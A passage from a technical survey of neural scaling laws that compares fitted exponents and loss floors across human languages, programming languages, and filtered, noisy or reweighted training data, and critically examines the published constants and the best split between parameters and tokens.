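The curves for Hindi and Swahili visibly bend upwards at the high end, unlike those for the other languages. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to repeated training data. Their collection has only 770 million tokens of Swahili. The fitted constants imply that even at 10^18 operations, the low end of the comparison above, the best Swahili model would train on about 6 billion tokens, going through the same text almost eight times.

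To allow for this, they replace D with effective data, which counts repeated text at a discount. If a language has U unique tokens and the model trains on D tokens of it, the effective amount is

S(D) = D, if D is at most U

S(D) = U [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ], if D is larger than U

The fitted constant λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If λ were 0.5, ten passes through the text would be worth about as much as one pass through fresh text three times as long, and no number of passes could be worth more than three times the original text.

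The limit on effective data puts a second floor under the loss. With Swahili's constants and the invented λ of 0.5, the data term could never fall below about 0.9, however long the training or large the model. Anyone using a law without the correction would attribute this floor to Swahili itself, when it only reflects how much Swahili text the researchers had. The fitted E of 0.00 has a similar problem, since it implies that a large enough model could predict Swahili perfectly, which is impossible for any language. Longpre and colleagues note that for languages with so little text, it is hard to collect enough measurements before repetition begins.

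For models trained on several languages, effective data has further terms:

D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τ_i S(D_i) + τ_other S(D_other)

D_t is the text in the target language, the one being tested. Each D_i is the text in one of three other languages that often appear alongside it in training, and D_other is everything else. Each weight τ is the value of a token from one of these other sources relative to a token of the target language. If the target is Portuguese, for example, a weight of 0.2 for Spanish would make five Spanish tokens worth one Portuguese token.

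Longpre and colleagues tested their law by predicting the losses of held-out runs. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. On the largest single-language models, their law scored 0.88 and the ordinary two-variable law scored 0.68. On multilingual models, their law scored 0.89. The ordinary law scored −0.99 because it counts only the target language's tokens. On training mixtures left out of the fit, the separate terms for the three other languages raised the score from 0.66 to 0.82.

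#### How much one language helps another

They also measured transfer between languages directly. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of one language, then counted how many tokens a model trained half on that language and half on another needed to reach the same loss:

transfer score = (2d − d_bi)/d

Here d is the first model's 42 billion tokens, and d_bi is the bilingual model's total. A score of zero means that the bilingual model needed twice as many tokens overall, and so the same number in the target language, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. At a score of −0.4, it would need 2.4 times as many tokens, including 20% more in the target language.

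They ran the full experiment for pairs drawn from ten languages. They estimated the other scores from experiments that needed less compute, in which they continued training a multilingual model on one language at a time. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. Across all pairs, the scores in the two directions were almost uncorrelated (−0.11).

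In a further set of runs, they trained models on K languages in equal shares and fitted a law in which K multiplies the reducible terms:

L = E + A K^0.11/N^α + B K^(−0.04)/D_t^β

Adding languages makes the model term slightly larger and the data term slightly smaller. To go from K to 4K languages without losing quality, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. The formula assumes that adding languages changes the coefficients but not the exponents, so its good fit supports that assumption only indirectly.

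Longpre and colleagues found that both the shared vocabulary and multilingual training raised the loss at a given amount of computation, most clearly for English. They conclude that English gains less from other languages than those languages gain from English.

### Seven programming languages

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained separate models on Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust. For each language, they combined ten model sizes, from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, with six amounts of data, from 2 to 64 billion tokens, for a total of 420 runs. All the models had the same architecture. The training texts were parallel, with versions of the same programs in Python and in the other languages.

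Yang and colleagues found that Python had the largest exponents for both model size and data, and Rust had notably smaller ones. In general, interpreted languages, which a computer runs line by line, had larger exponents than compiled languages, which it first translates into machine code. C# had the lowest floor, followed by Java and Rust at about the same level, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. They attribute the differences in floors to how tightly each language restricts what a programmer can write.

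A separate experiment in the same paper casts doubt on Java's place in that order. Models were trained on 64 billion tokens of one language, going through the text twice, to see whether adding a second language would have been a better use of the computation. Java ended at a loss of 0.903, JavaScript at 0.542 and TypeScript at 0.535. If Java really has a lower floor than the other two, its loss must still be far above it. The Java result may also be unusual, since replacing the second pass with C# cut Java's loss by 20.6%, whereas no second language cut the loss of any of the other six by more than about 5%.

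Python has both the highest floor and the largest exponents. This may reflect a real property of Python, but a fit that sets the floor too high also produces this combination, as the ATLAS constants suggest. The paper's discussion of the exponents gives no margins of error that would help decide between these explanations.

Yang and colleagues also conclude from the exponents that a language with a high data exponent β relative to its model exponent α, such as Python, favours larger training sets. This is doubtful, because the best number of parameters grows with computation C as C^(β/(α + β)), so a higher β means a larger share of additional computation should go to the model.

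### From Python to Rust and back

The same paper fits scaling laws to code translation, in which a model predicts a program in one language from its equivalent in another. Programmers translated 50 Python files into the other six languages by hand, which gave test data for all 42 directions. Unlike the fits to the 420 runs, these come from one family of models, trained on all seven languages and scored on every direction. They therefore compare test sets, as the studies of a single model family do.

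The table shows five pairs, reading the rows of the published table as source languages.

| Direction | α | β | Reverse direction | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python to Rust | 0.36 | 0.46 | Rust to Python | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Python to Java | 0.11 | 0.25 | Java to Python | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Go to Rust | 1.24 | 0.39 | Rust to Go | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| C# to Rust | 1.32 | 0.87 | Rust to C# | 0.17 | 0.14 |
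| JavaScript to TypeScript | 0.47 | 0.98 | TypeScript to JavaScript | 0.21 | 1.20 |

Taken literally, the exponents imply that doubling the model's size removes 22% of the model term for translation from Python to Rust, but only 9% from Rust to Python. For all six of Rust's partners, α is larger for translation into Rust than out of it. This is the reverse of the single-language result, where Rust had smaller exponents than Python. The two tasks are different, because in translation the Python version already specifies what the Rust program has to do. Still, Rust does not have small exponents in general.

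Several of the constants are not believable. For TypeScript to JavaScript, the data exponent is 1.20 and B is 40.06. The paper's numbers make sense only if N and D are in billions, and the law then predicts a loss above 40 after a billion tokens of training, whereas guessing at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.5. The model exponents above 1, for Go to Rust and C# to Rust, are equally suspect. Such values usually mean that the data did not determine the constants well. Each direction had only 50 test files, averaging 464 tokens.

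Yang and colleagues also fit a law for models trained on each program next to its translation. They cite its printed α of 6.404 as a sign that these models use their size efficiently. With A = 0.0508, however, that α would give their smallest model (0.2 billion parameters) a loss of about 1,500, so it looks like a misprint, perhaps for 0.6404. The β of 0.8829 may also be an error, because it matches to four digits the value they give for models trained without paired programs.

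### Code and ordinary text

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in a different paper called *Scaling Laws for Code*, asked how code as a whole compares with natural language. They trained 117 models of about 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of public code in many programming languages. As test data they used 6.3 million tokens of a company's private code, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Their fit was

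L(N,D) = 0.2193 + 534.4/N^0.4853 + 76.07/D^0.2983

The fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, mainly to ordinary text, had a floor of 1.69 and exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. The data exponent is almost the same in the two fits, but for code the model-size exponent is higher and the floor is far lower. Different tokenizers and architectures may account for part of this. Luo and colleagues also compared code with natural language by plotting fitted surfaces, with each kind of text scored on its own test set. They too found that loss was lower for code and fell more with bigger models. Code needed much more additional data than ordinary text for the same reduction in loss.

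The low floor depends on the formula. Luo and colleagues also fitted the Farseer law, a more flexible formula in which the exponent for data changes with model size. It fitted the same 117 runs slightly better, with a mean error of 0.82% instead of 1.03%, and its floor is practically zero. Its data exponent falls from 0.35 for a model with 0.2 billion parameters to 0.19 for one with 3.2 billion. This spread is twice what Gordon, Duh and Kaplan found between their language pairs, even though all the runs here used the same text.

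#### How many tokens per parameter

They mainly conclude that code needs more training tokens per parameter. With exponents of 0.49 and 0.30, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.38 and that of tokens as C^0.62, so the ratio of tokens to parameters rises by about 70% with each tenfold increase in computation. To test this, they trained three more models with the same large budget, 5.36 × 10^21 operations.

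| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

The usual rule for ordinary text, from Hoffmann and colleagues, is about 20 tokens per parameter. For code, the Farseer law had predicted a best ratio of 150, and the model trained at that ratio did best. The difference in loss is only 1.2%, but by the fitted two-variable law, closing it would take about 1.5 times the computation.

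The experiment supports a high ratio for this code, but it does not show that code differs from ordinary text, because Luo and colleagues did not train natural-language models at the same three ratios. Other results suggest that the two may be similar. In the GitHub analysis by Hoffmann and colleagues, the best ratio hardly changed with the amount of computation. Longpre and colleagues' published constants imply a best ratio for ordinary text well above 20. When the two exponents are equal, the ratio is (B/A)^(1/α), or about 110 for Chinese, 130 for French, 160 for English and Russian, and 170 for Hindi. These values are also uncertain, since most of those runs used far more data than the usual rule recommends. But they are close to the 150 for code, so a high ratio may reflect the training set-up as much as the kind of text.

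The two studies of code also disagree with each other. Yang and colleagues fitted a law to models trained on a mixture of the seven languages, with shares chosen to improve the average result. Its floor of 0.20 is close to the 0.22 that Luo and colleagues found, but its exponents are 0.22 for model size and 0.69 for data, whereas Luo and colleagues found 0.49 and 0.30. Under Yang and colleagues' law, most additional computation should go into larger models, while under Luo and colleagues' law it should go into more data. Yang and colleagues included translation in their loss, which may explain some of the conflict. Still, such a large difference between the two studies makes it hard to trust smaller differences between individual programming languages.

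### Do programming languages differ more than human languages?

The apparent contrast between human and programming languages arises partly because the studies compared different quantities. Longpre and colleagues compared human languages by their curves of total loss, which can look parallel even when the exponents differ. Yang and colleagues compared programming languages by their fitted exponents. The exponents for the human languages in ATLAS also differ, ranging from 0.26 to 0.64. The exponents agree most closely in the translation study by Gordon and colleagues, where all the models translated into English.

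The largest model in ATLAS is also about 900 times the size of the smallest, while the 420 runs on code cover a 31-fold range of model sizes and a 32-fold range of data. Over a narrow range, many combinations of floor and exponent fit almost equally well, so some of the differences between programming languages could be artifacts of the fitting. Even a wide range doesn't guarantee a reliable fit, as the English and French constants show.

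Repetition explains the bend in the Hindi and Swahili curves, and probably Swahili's strange constants. It cannot explain the rest of the spread in ATLAS, because English, French and Russian all had ample text and their values still ranged from 0.41 to 0.64.

The unit of loss cannot explain a difference in exponents, but it could affect how the languages rank by loss floor. A C# program usually needs more brackets, type names and other routine elements than an equivalent Python program. These are easy to predict, so they lower the average loss per token even if the whole program is no easier to predict. It would be fairer to compare the total loss on equivalent programs in each language.

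The best reason to take the differences between programming languages seriously is that the training text was parallel. Web pages in Swahili and English differ in subject as well as language, but Yang and colleagues kept the content of the programs much the same, which should have made the curves more alike. The parallel text may also have introduced a bias. Python was the hub of the collection, with every other language paired to it. If most of the other programs are translations from Python, they may be more regular than code that people wrote directly in those languages, just as translated German is easier to predict than original German. That would help explain why Python has the highest floor, but not why it has the largest exponents, because Ghorbani and colleagues found larger exponents for translated text.

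A real difference between Python and Rust is therefore plausible, but these experiments do not establish it. Retraining the same models with a different tokenizer would be a useful test, since changing the tokenizer was enough to reverse the order of English and French in ATLAS. If Python kept its lead over Rust under several tokenizers, the case for a real difference would be much stronger.

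## Changing the mixture, noise or quality of the training data

Comparing languages changes both the training text and the test text. To isolate the effect of the training text, researchers filter it, damage it or change its proportions, train new models on each version, and score them all on the same test sets. Two large studies of machine translation found that almost all such changes affected the coefficient but not the exponent. An even larger 2026 study of web text found that the exponents changed too.

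### Filtered and damaged translation data

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained English-to-German models on random subsets of several training texts, from 1 million up to 512 million sentence pairs. (NMT stands for neural machine translation.) They produced 20 curves in all, each with ten sizes of dataset. For a model of fixed size they used the law

L(D) = B (1/D + k)^β

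D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, and k is a constant that shrinks as the model grows. When 1/D is much larger than k, data is the bottleneck and the loss is close to B/D^β. Once 1/D is much smaller than k, the loss levels off near B k^β, which only a larger model can lower. The formula has no separate term for irreducible loss, so β is an exponent of the total loss.

The filtering experiments started from ParaCrawl, a web crawl with about 750 million English–German pairs, many of them misaligned or badly translated. One filter, Bicleaner, combines fixed rules with a classifier trained to recognise translations, and it kept about 300 million pairs. The other, contrastive data selection, scores each pair with two translation models, only one of which has had extra training on trusted text, and it kept the better-scoring half.

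To study noise, they added it to a clean corpus. They replaced 10% of the characters with random ones, deleted 15% of the words, and shuffled 10% of the sentences so that they no longer matched their translations. They did this to the English and German sides separately.

The table gives the fitted constants and the plateau that they imply for a model with six encoder and six decoder layers.

| Training data | Exponent β | Coefficient B | Plateau |
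|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl, unfiltered | 0.278 | 2.50 | 0.98 |
| Web crawl, contrastive selection | 0.278 | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| Web crawl, Bicleaner | 0.278 | 2.13 | 0.99 |
| Clean corpus | 0.296 | 1.97 | 0.87 |
| Clean corpus, noise in the English | 0.296 | 2.22 | 1.00 |
| Clean corpus, noise in the German | 0.296 | 2.77 | 1.98 |

Filtering lowered the coefficient by up to 15%. As long as data is the bottleneck, a model therefore needs 1.8 times as many unfiltered pairs as Bicleaner-filtered pairs to reach any given loss. But Bicleaner removed 60% of the crawl, leaving about 300 million pairs. By this law, the full 750 million pairs are equivalent to about 420 million filtered ones, so a model large enough to benefit from all of them would do better without the filter. For the model tested, the choice hardly matters with plenty of data, because all three loss curves level off at the same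 value.

While data was scarce, noise also acted like a loss of data. Noise in the English multiplied the number of pairs needed by 1.5, and noise in the German multiplied it by 3.2. The plateaus differ, however, so no amount of noisy text would make this model match one trained on clean text. Bansal and colleagues leave open whether a larger model would close the gap. If the test sentences are clean, part of the gap caused by noise in the German is unavoidable, since even a perfect model of the noisy German would assign some probability to random characters and missing words.

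The exponent also stayed at about 0.28 when they switched from their in-house corpus to ParaCrawl, although the two came from different crawling systems. It was similar on most of the 14 test sets too, including those with original German and those with translated German. Ghorbani and colleagues had found very different exponents for these two kinds of German when they enlarged the model. Likewise, Held and colleagues found that the curves for regional varieties of English stayed parallel when they added data but not when they enlarged the model.

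The evidence for a constant exponent is less direct than it looks in the table. Bansal and colleagues fitted one shared exponent to each group of curves and judged that it described the points well, rather than measuring an exponent for each filter and comparing them. Repeated runs on small datasets varied by up to 2% in loss, which in a simulation produced a standard deviation of 0.02 in the exponent, so the shared fit could hide differences of roughly that size. The training recipe matters at least as much. When they chose the best dropout rate (the share of the network that training switches off at random) for each dataset size, the exponent changed from 0.27 to 0.23.

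#### Noise as missing data

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, wrote noise into the two-variable law:

L(N,D,Q) = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ)

Q is the share of undamaged training samples. The translation experiments trained a small model on 0.5 to 2 million sentence pairs, and the language modelling experiments trained a small model on 0.1 to 10 billion tokens of web text. Q ranged from 0.5 to 1. In each damaged sample, half of the tokens were overwritten, with blanks for translation and with random tokens for language modelling. The fits gave β = 0.25 and γ = 0.17 for translation, and about 0.40 for both in language modelling.

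They interpret values of γ below 1 as a sign that the models tolerate noise well, but tolerance depends on the ratio γ/β, because in this formula D noisy samples are worth D·Q^(γ/β) clean ones. With half of the samples damaged, the language model learned as if it had 50% of the data, so the damaged samples contributed nothing. The translation model learned as if it had 62%, so its damaged samples were worth about a quarter as much as clean ones.

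This agrees with Bansal and colleagues that noise changes the coefficient, but here too the formula assumes a single β, and each task had only one model size and three amounts of data. The law also implies that noise stops mattering when data is unlimited, whereas Bansal and colleagues' noisy corpora ended at higher plateaus. Subramanyam and colleagues' translation data stopped at 2 million pairs, too early to see a plateau. The type of noise may also matter. If the damage is confined to certain samples, a model can learn to recognise them and predict clean text normally. This is harder when any sentence may contain a few wrong characters.

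#### Back-translation lowers the exponent

Random errors tend to average out over many examples. To study systematic errors, Bansal and colleagues used back-translation, a standard way to make more training data. They took the German half of their corpus and generated the English half with a German-to-English model. A model trained without sentences about animals, for example, will mistranslate them in the same way each time.

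On back-translated text the exponent was about 0.20, compared with 0.27 for human translations. Ten times as much data would therefore reduce the loss by about 36% instead of 46%, as long as data was the bottleneck. The difference between the exponents is probably real, since it is more than three times the standard deviation of 0.02. This means the disadvantage of back-translated text grows with the size of the dataset, and using a fixed multiple of the data can't make up for it.

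They generated the English with models of four sizes, from 2 to 64 encoder layers. The same exponent fitted the results for all four texts. Better models lowered the coefficient slightly, from 2.34 to 2.22, and the plateau from about 1.34 to 1.16. When data is scarce, a poor back-translation model is therefore almost as useful as a good one, and the difference shows only with large datasets.

### Changing the shares of two languages

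Changing the mixture weights is a milder intervention because it affects how often a model sees each kind of text but not the text itself. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues trained over 200 models, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, on two language pairs at a time. The combinations were English into German and Chinese, English into German and French, and German and Chinese into English. They varied the weight of the first pair from 0 to 1. Each pair had at least 600 million sentences, enough that model size limited performance.

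For each language pair and each weight they fitted the one-variable law:

L(N) = E + A_w/N^α

The coefficient A_w rose steeply as the weight fell. The exponents and floors barely changed, and all their estimates were within two standard deviations of each other. The researchers then fitted all the weights together, with one exponent and one floor for each language pair. This reduced the constants from 24 to 10 and fitted the losses almost as well. This is stronger evidence than a fit with a shared exponent alone, because the researchers had also let the exponents vary and found that they barely did.

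#### Effective parameters

A constant exponent makes it possible to express the effect of a mixture as a change in model size. The effective number of parameters for a language pair, N_eff, is the size of a model trained only on that pair that would reach the same loss. With A_1 as the coefficient at a weight of 1, the two losses are equal when

A_w/N^α = A_1/N_eff^α

so that

N_eff = (A_1/A_w)^(1/α) N

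The fraction N_eff/N does not depend on N. For example, if the exponent is 0.3, a coefficient 23% above A_1 means that the pair effectively gets half the model's parameters, whether the model has 20 million or 1 billion. If the weight also changed the exponent or the floor, the fraction would vary with model size and be much less useful.

For translation out of English, the effective fraction of the model's parameters available to a language pair was close to the pair's weight in training over most of the range. A model that spent 30% of its training on German translated into German about as well as a German-only model 30% of its size. The two languages gained little from being trained together. At very low weights the fraction was larger than the weight, and a pair with a weight of 5% effectively had more than 15% of the parameters.

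Models translating into English gained considerably more, with the fraction above 30% at a weight of 5%. Fernandes and colleagues do not know whether this is because the shared output language was English or because a network can more easily share what it uses to process two input languages than what it uses to produce two output languages. A test with two languages translated into German would help separate these explanations.

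German benefited no more from sharing a model with French than with Chinese, although many practitioners expect similar languages to help each other more. In ATLAS, Longpre and colleagues found instead that languages with the same script helped each other more than languages with different scripts. Unlike the German comparison, ATLAS counted training tokens, and text from related languages can reduce the number a language needs. In the German comparison, every language pair already had more text than the models could fully use, so text from another language could add little. The German result also comes from a single comparison of three well-resourced languages.

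The largest models with weights of 5% or less were trained on only part of that pair's text, so their losses were still falling when training ended. The researchers extrapolated the training curves and used the estimated losses in the fits. This affected only two models in each combination, but they were the ones most likely to show a change in the exponent. The study also fixed the amount of data, so it provides no evidence about β. Within these limits, it supports a simple rule for balancing languages, which the researchers also used to predict losses at new weights.

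### Twenty-three versions of a web corpus

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, applied the same idea to ordinary language models. They made 23 versions of a web corpus from Common Crawl and trained over 2,000 models, more than 100 on each version. All the models had the same design and tokenizer, and none was trained on the same document twice. The researchers tested them on a held-out part of the crawl and on 16 other kinds of English text, and fitted the two-variable law with all five constants free.

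They produced 14 versions by filtering. The table shows the fitted constants for the starting text and four filtered versions. The first filtered version applies one filter to the starting text, and the second adds another. The last two are alternatives, each made from the second.

| Version | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages removed | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
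| Also pages with code and garbled text removed | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Then only pages with a high PageRank | 1,959 | 0.30 | 210 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Or exact duplicates removed | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

(PageRank scores a web page by the links that point to it.) Every constant changes, and stricter filtering does not improve them all. Removing offensive pages raised the model exponent α from 0.26 to 0.44, which is good for large models, but it also raised the coefficient A sixfold and lowered the data exponent. The next filters brought α back down. Coefficients tended to rise and fall with their exponents, which may be due to the fitting as much as to the text.

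For the other nine versions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote web pages as encyclopedia-style articles, as questions and answers, or as textbook chapters. The researchers used each style alone and in two blends with ordinary pages. They found α = 0.38 and β = 0.32 for raw web text, and α = 0.47 and β = 0.29 for questions and answers. The floors in this comparison hardly differed, ranging from 1.41 to 1.53 including the blends.

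#### Why the two groups are not comparable

The filtering experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and up to 40 billion tokens, while the rewriting experiments used models of up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens. Fits over different ranges can give different constants even for the same text, and that seems to have happened here. Unfiltered web pages had a data exponent of 0.32 and a floor of 1.42 in the rewriting experiments, while the starting text of the filtering experiments had an exponent of 0.23 and a floor of 0.35. These two texts should be very similar, yet their data exponents differ more than those of any two filtered versions in the table. Comparing a filtered version with a rewritten one would therefore mostly measure the difference between the two experimental designs.

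The losses may be on different scales. For 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, the constants give a loss of about 5.3 for raw web text in the rewriting group and about 13 for the starting text in the filtering group. Guessing at random from the tokenizer's 128,000 tokens would give only 11.8. Unless the printed constants are wrong, the filtering figures cannot be ordinary cross-entropy per token. They might be perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which would have different exponents. Comparisons within the filtering group are still possible, but its exponents should not be compared with those of other studies.

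#### Rankings that change with scale

Ardalani and colleagues report that the fitted curves for different versions of the training text often cross, so the best text for a small model may not be the best for a large one. The ranking also depends on whether computation, data or model size is the limiting resource. Blends of rewritten and ordinary text worked better than either kind alone, but the best proportion changed with scale.

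Some of these crossings lie far outside the range of the experiments. At 10 billion tokens, the data term B/D^β is much smaller for the deduplicated text than for the starting text. The starting text has the larger exponent, so its data term must eventually become the smaller one, but by the published constants this happens only beyond about 3 trillion tokens, about 75 times the largest training set in the group. The general warning to test a filter near the scale at which it will be used doesn't depend on such distant crossings.

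Their estimates of the savings from deduplication have the same weakness. They calculate that removing exact duplicates, which left 83% of the text, cut the computation needed for a given loss by a factor of 100. Removing near-duplicates as well cut it by a further factor of 10, which should give a total of 1,000, but they report a total of 300. The discrepancy may arise because each factor comes from a different point on the extrapolated curves. Deduplication plausibly reduces computation by more than it reduces the volume of text, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

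The apparent effect of a filter also depended heavily on the test text, while rewriting had a consistent effect across kinds of text. When the researchers ranked the filtered versions by their data exponent, the rankings on different test sets had an average correlation of only 0.32, compared with 0.91 for the rewritten versions.

### The best split between parameters and tokens

If exponents depend on the training text, so does the best way to spend a fixed amount of computation. Since a training run takes C = 6ND operations, choosing N also fixes D at C/(6N). The reducible loss is then

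A/N^α + B (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N = G (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) (C/6)^(1−a)

with a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α + β)).

The floor does not affect the best model size. The coefficients appear only in G, so a change in the data that moves only A or B shifts the best model size by the same factor at every budget. If both exponents are 0.3, for example, doubling B cuts the best N to about a third and triples the best D. A developer could measure that shift once on small models and rely on it at larger budgets. A change in the exponents alters a, so its effect on the best model size grows with the budget.

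Ardalani and colleagues report a = 0.477 for their starting text and a = 0.299 for the same text with offensive pages removed. Suppose a developer has 100 times as much computation as before. With the starting text, the model should have 100^0.477, or about 9 times, as many parameters and train on about 11 times as many tokens. With the filtered text, it should have only about 4 times as many parameters and train on about 25 times as many tokens. If the best ratio was previously 20 tokens per parameter for both texts, it would now be about 25 for the starting text and 127 for the filtered text.

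#### How much of the spread is extrapolation

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. According to Ardalani and colleagues, with the same amount of training compute, the best number of parameters varies between the filtered versions by a factor of up to 14, the best number of tokens by 13, and the ratio of tokens to parameters by 182.

These three figures describe the same spread. At a fixed budget, the product of parameters (N) and tokens (D) is constant, so a text that needs 14 times fewer parameters also needs about 14 times more tokens. Here the token factor is 13, so the ratio of tokens to parameters changes by a factor of 14 × 13 = 182.

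Most of the spread comes from extrapolation. That budget is about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, roughly 20,000 times the compute needed to train 8 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. Over that increase in compute, the difference between a = 0.477 and a = 0.299 alone multiplies the gap between the two ratios by 34. If these two texts mark the ends of the reported range, their best ratios differed by a factor of only about 5 at the upper end of the experiments.

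The result is also sensitive to the fit. A table elsewhere in the paper lists different exponents for the same texts, which give values of about 0.42 and 0.31 for a. With these values, the same extrapolation multiplies the gap by 8 instead of 34.

Even the choice of formula can produce a spread of this size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted two laws to the same 404 training runs. One was the usual two-variable law. The other raises the sum of the two reducible terms to a power k:

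L(N,D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

If k is below 1, extra parameters help a model more when it has more data. With k at about 0.4, this law's predictions for the runs that used the most compute were off by 0.6% on average, compared with 2.3% for the usual law. Although the training text was the same for both, the two laws give optimal ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of about 10 at ten times the largest compute budget measured, and by about 100 at the budgets of leading models.

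In the filtering study, all the versions share one formula, so errors from the formula may partly cancel. But changing the formula can produce a 100-fold difference, so a 182-fold difference cannot be attributed to the text with much confidence. Videau and colleagues also found that, as computation increased, the best ratio fell in one set of runs and rose in another, which they attribute to differences in data and architecture.

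Another reason for caution is that Hoffmann and colleagues found similar values of a for web pages and code, 0.50 and 0.53. It would be odd if removing offensive pages from a crawl changed the best split several times as much as replacing web pages with code.

#### What a wrong split costs

Developers often keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed as they scale up. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) derives how this affects the loss. When compute is split optimally between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute with exponent αβ/(α + β). With a fixed ratio, whichever of the parameter and token terms falls more slowly eventually dominates the reducible loss, and the exponent drops to half the smaller of α and β.

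A fixed ratio would lower the exponent for the starting text in the filtering study from 0.122 to 0.115, which is hardly noticeable. Once offensive pages are removed, the exponent would fall from 0.128 to 0.090, so each tenfold increase in computation would remove 19% of the reducible loss instead of 26%. If the fitted exponents are right, a fixed ratio is therefore safe for some texts but wastes considerable computation on others.

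#### Earlier and related evidence

The suggestion that data affects the split between parameters and tokens is older than the filtering study. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended about one token per parameter, and Hoffmann and colleagues about 21. According to Ardalani and colleagues, *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), a report on a Chinese company's language models, speculated that differences in training data might explain part of this disagreement. Two later studies, cited by Videau and colleagues, traced the gap to how the earlier teams counted parameters and operations and tuned the training, which leaves less of it for differences in data to explain.

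*Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) provides further evidence from particle physics, using models that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Models trained from scratch did best with a balanced split between parameters and data. After pretraining on a mixture of simulated jets, the best split strongly favoured data. Because pretraining adds a stage of training as well as new data, this comparison shows less about dataset composition than the title suggests.

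### Why the translation studies found stable exponents

The studies compared exponents differently. Bansal and colleagues tested whether one exponent fit a whole group of curves well enough, which it would unless the curves clearly disagreed. Ardalani and colleagues fitted five free constants to each text. Because these constants can compensate for one another, as they seem to have done in ATLAS, the fitted exponents would have differed somewhat even if the true ones had been equal.

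The two sets of exponents in the filtering study give a rough idea of how much of the variation is of this kind. Across the five texts in the table above, α varies by 0.18 in the first set but only 0.08 in the second. β varies by 0.07 in both sets and is highest for the starting text each time. The large jump in α after offensive pages were removed is therefore doubtful, while the lower β of the filtered texts is more credible. The researchers also report that the texts still differed under a more stable fitting method that keeps the floor from collapsing to zero. Refitting all the filtered texts with a shared α and β, as Fernandes and colleagues did for their mixture weights, would show how much worse the predictions become.

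The translation studies also differ from the filtering study in design. They mostly varied one resource at a time, so there are fewer constants to confuse with one another. Bansal and colleagues also used a law that combines data and model size inside one power, whereas the filtering study adds separate terms for the two. On the 404 runs that Videau and colleagues analysed, the separate terms gave a data exponent of 0.24 and the combined form gave 0.39, so exponents from the two kinds of law are not interchangeable.

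The interventions may also have differed in kind. Changing the weight of German leaves the German text as it was, and random noise hides patterns in the text without replacing them with others, so it is unsurprising that models still learn the same patterns at the same rate, but less efficiently. Filtering a web crawl, by contrast, changes which subjects and styles the text contains. Bansal and colleagues also filtered a web crawl, but they selected for accurate translation, and the source sentence supplies the content of a translation model's output. A language model has to predict the content as well, so its exponents might be more sensitive to what the filter removes. None of the studies tested this directly.

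Repetitive text may change the shape of the scaling curve in a way that adjusting the law's constants cannot describe. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues analysed over 400 models and found cases where performance improved more slowly with scale than the usual laws predict. Two of the main causes they identify are high data density, roughly how tightly the documents cluster, and a poor split between model size and data. If that is right, deduplication could straighten a curve that had begun to flatten, which would appear as a change in β or in the floor in a fit with fixed exponents.

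The studies come closest to agreeing on the effect of model-written text. Back-translation lowered the data exponent from 0.27 to 0.20. Rewriting web pages as questions and answers lowered it from 0.32 to 0.29, a much smaller change that could be due to error in the fit. When Ardalani and colleagues mixed the questions and answers with ordinary pages, the exponent was 0.34, slightly higher than for ordinary pages alone. Model-written text may therefore lower the exponent, if at all, only when it makes up the whole training set.

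## How reliably a difference in slope can be measured

Two fitted laws can have very different exponents and still give almost the same losses over the measured range. In this invented example, the first law has twice the exponent of the second. The columns give the number of parameters.

| Law | 10^8 | 10^9 | 10^10 | 10^11 | 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 1.0, A = 20, p = 0.20 | 1.502 | 1.317 | 1.200 | 1.126 | 1.080 |
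| E = 0.7, A = 5, p = 0.10 | 1.492 | 1.329 | 1.200 | 1.097 | 1.015 |

Between 100 million and 10 billion parameters, the two curves differ by at most 0.013 in loss. But their floors differ by 0.3, and their predictions at a trillion parameters differ by 0.064. Under the second law, a model with about 1.7 trillion parameters would reach a loss of 1.0, which no model could reach under the first.

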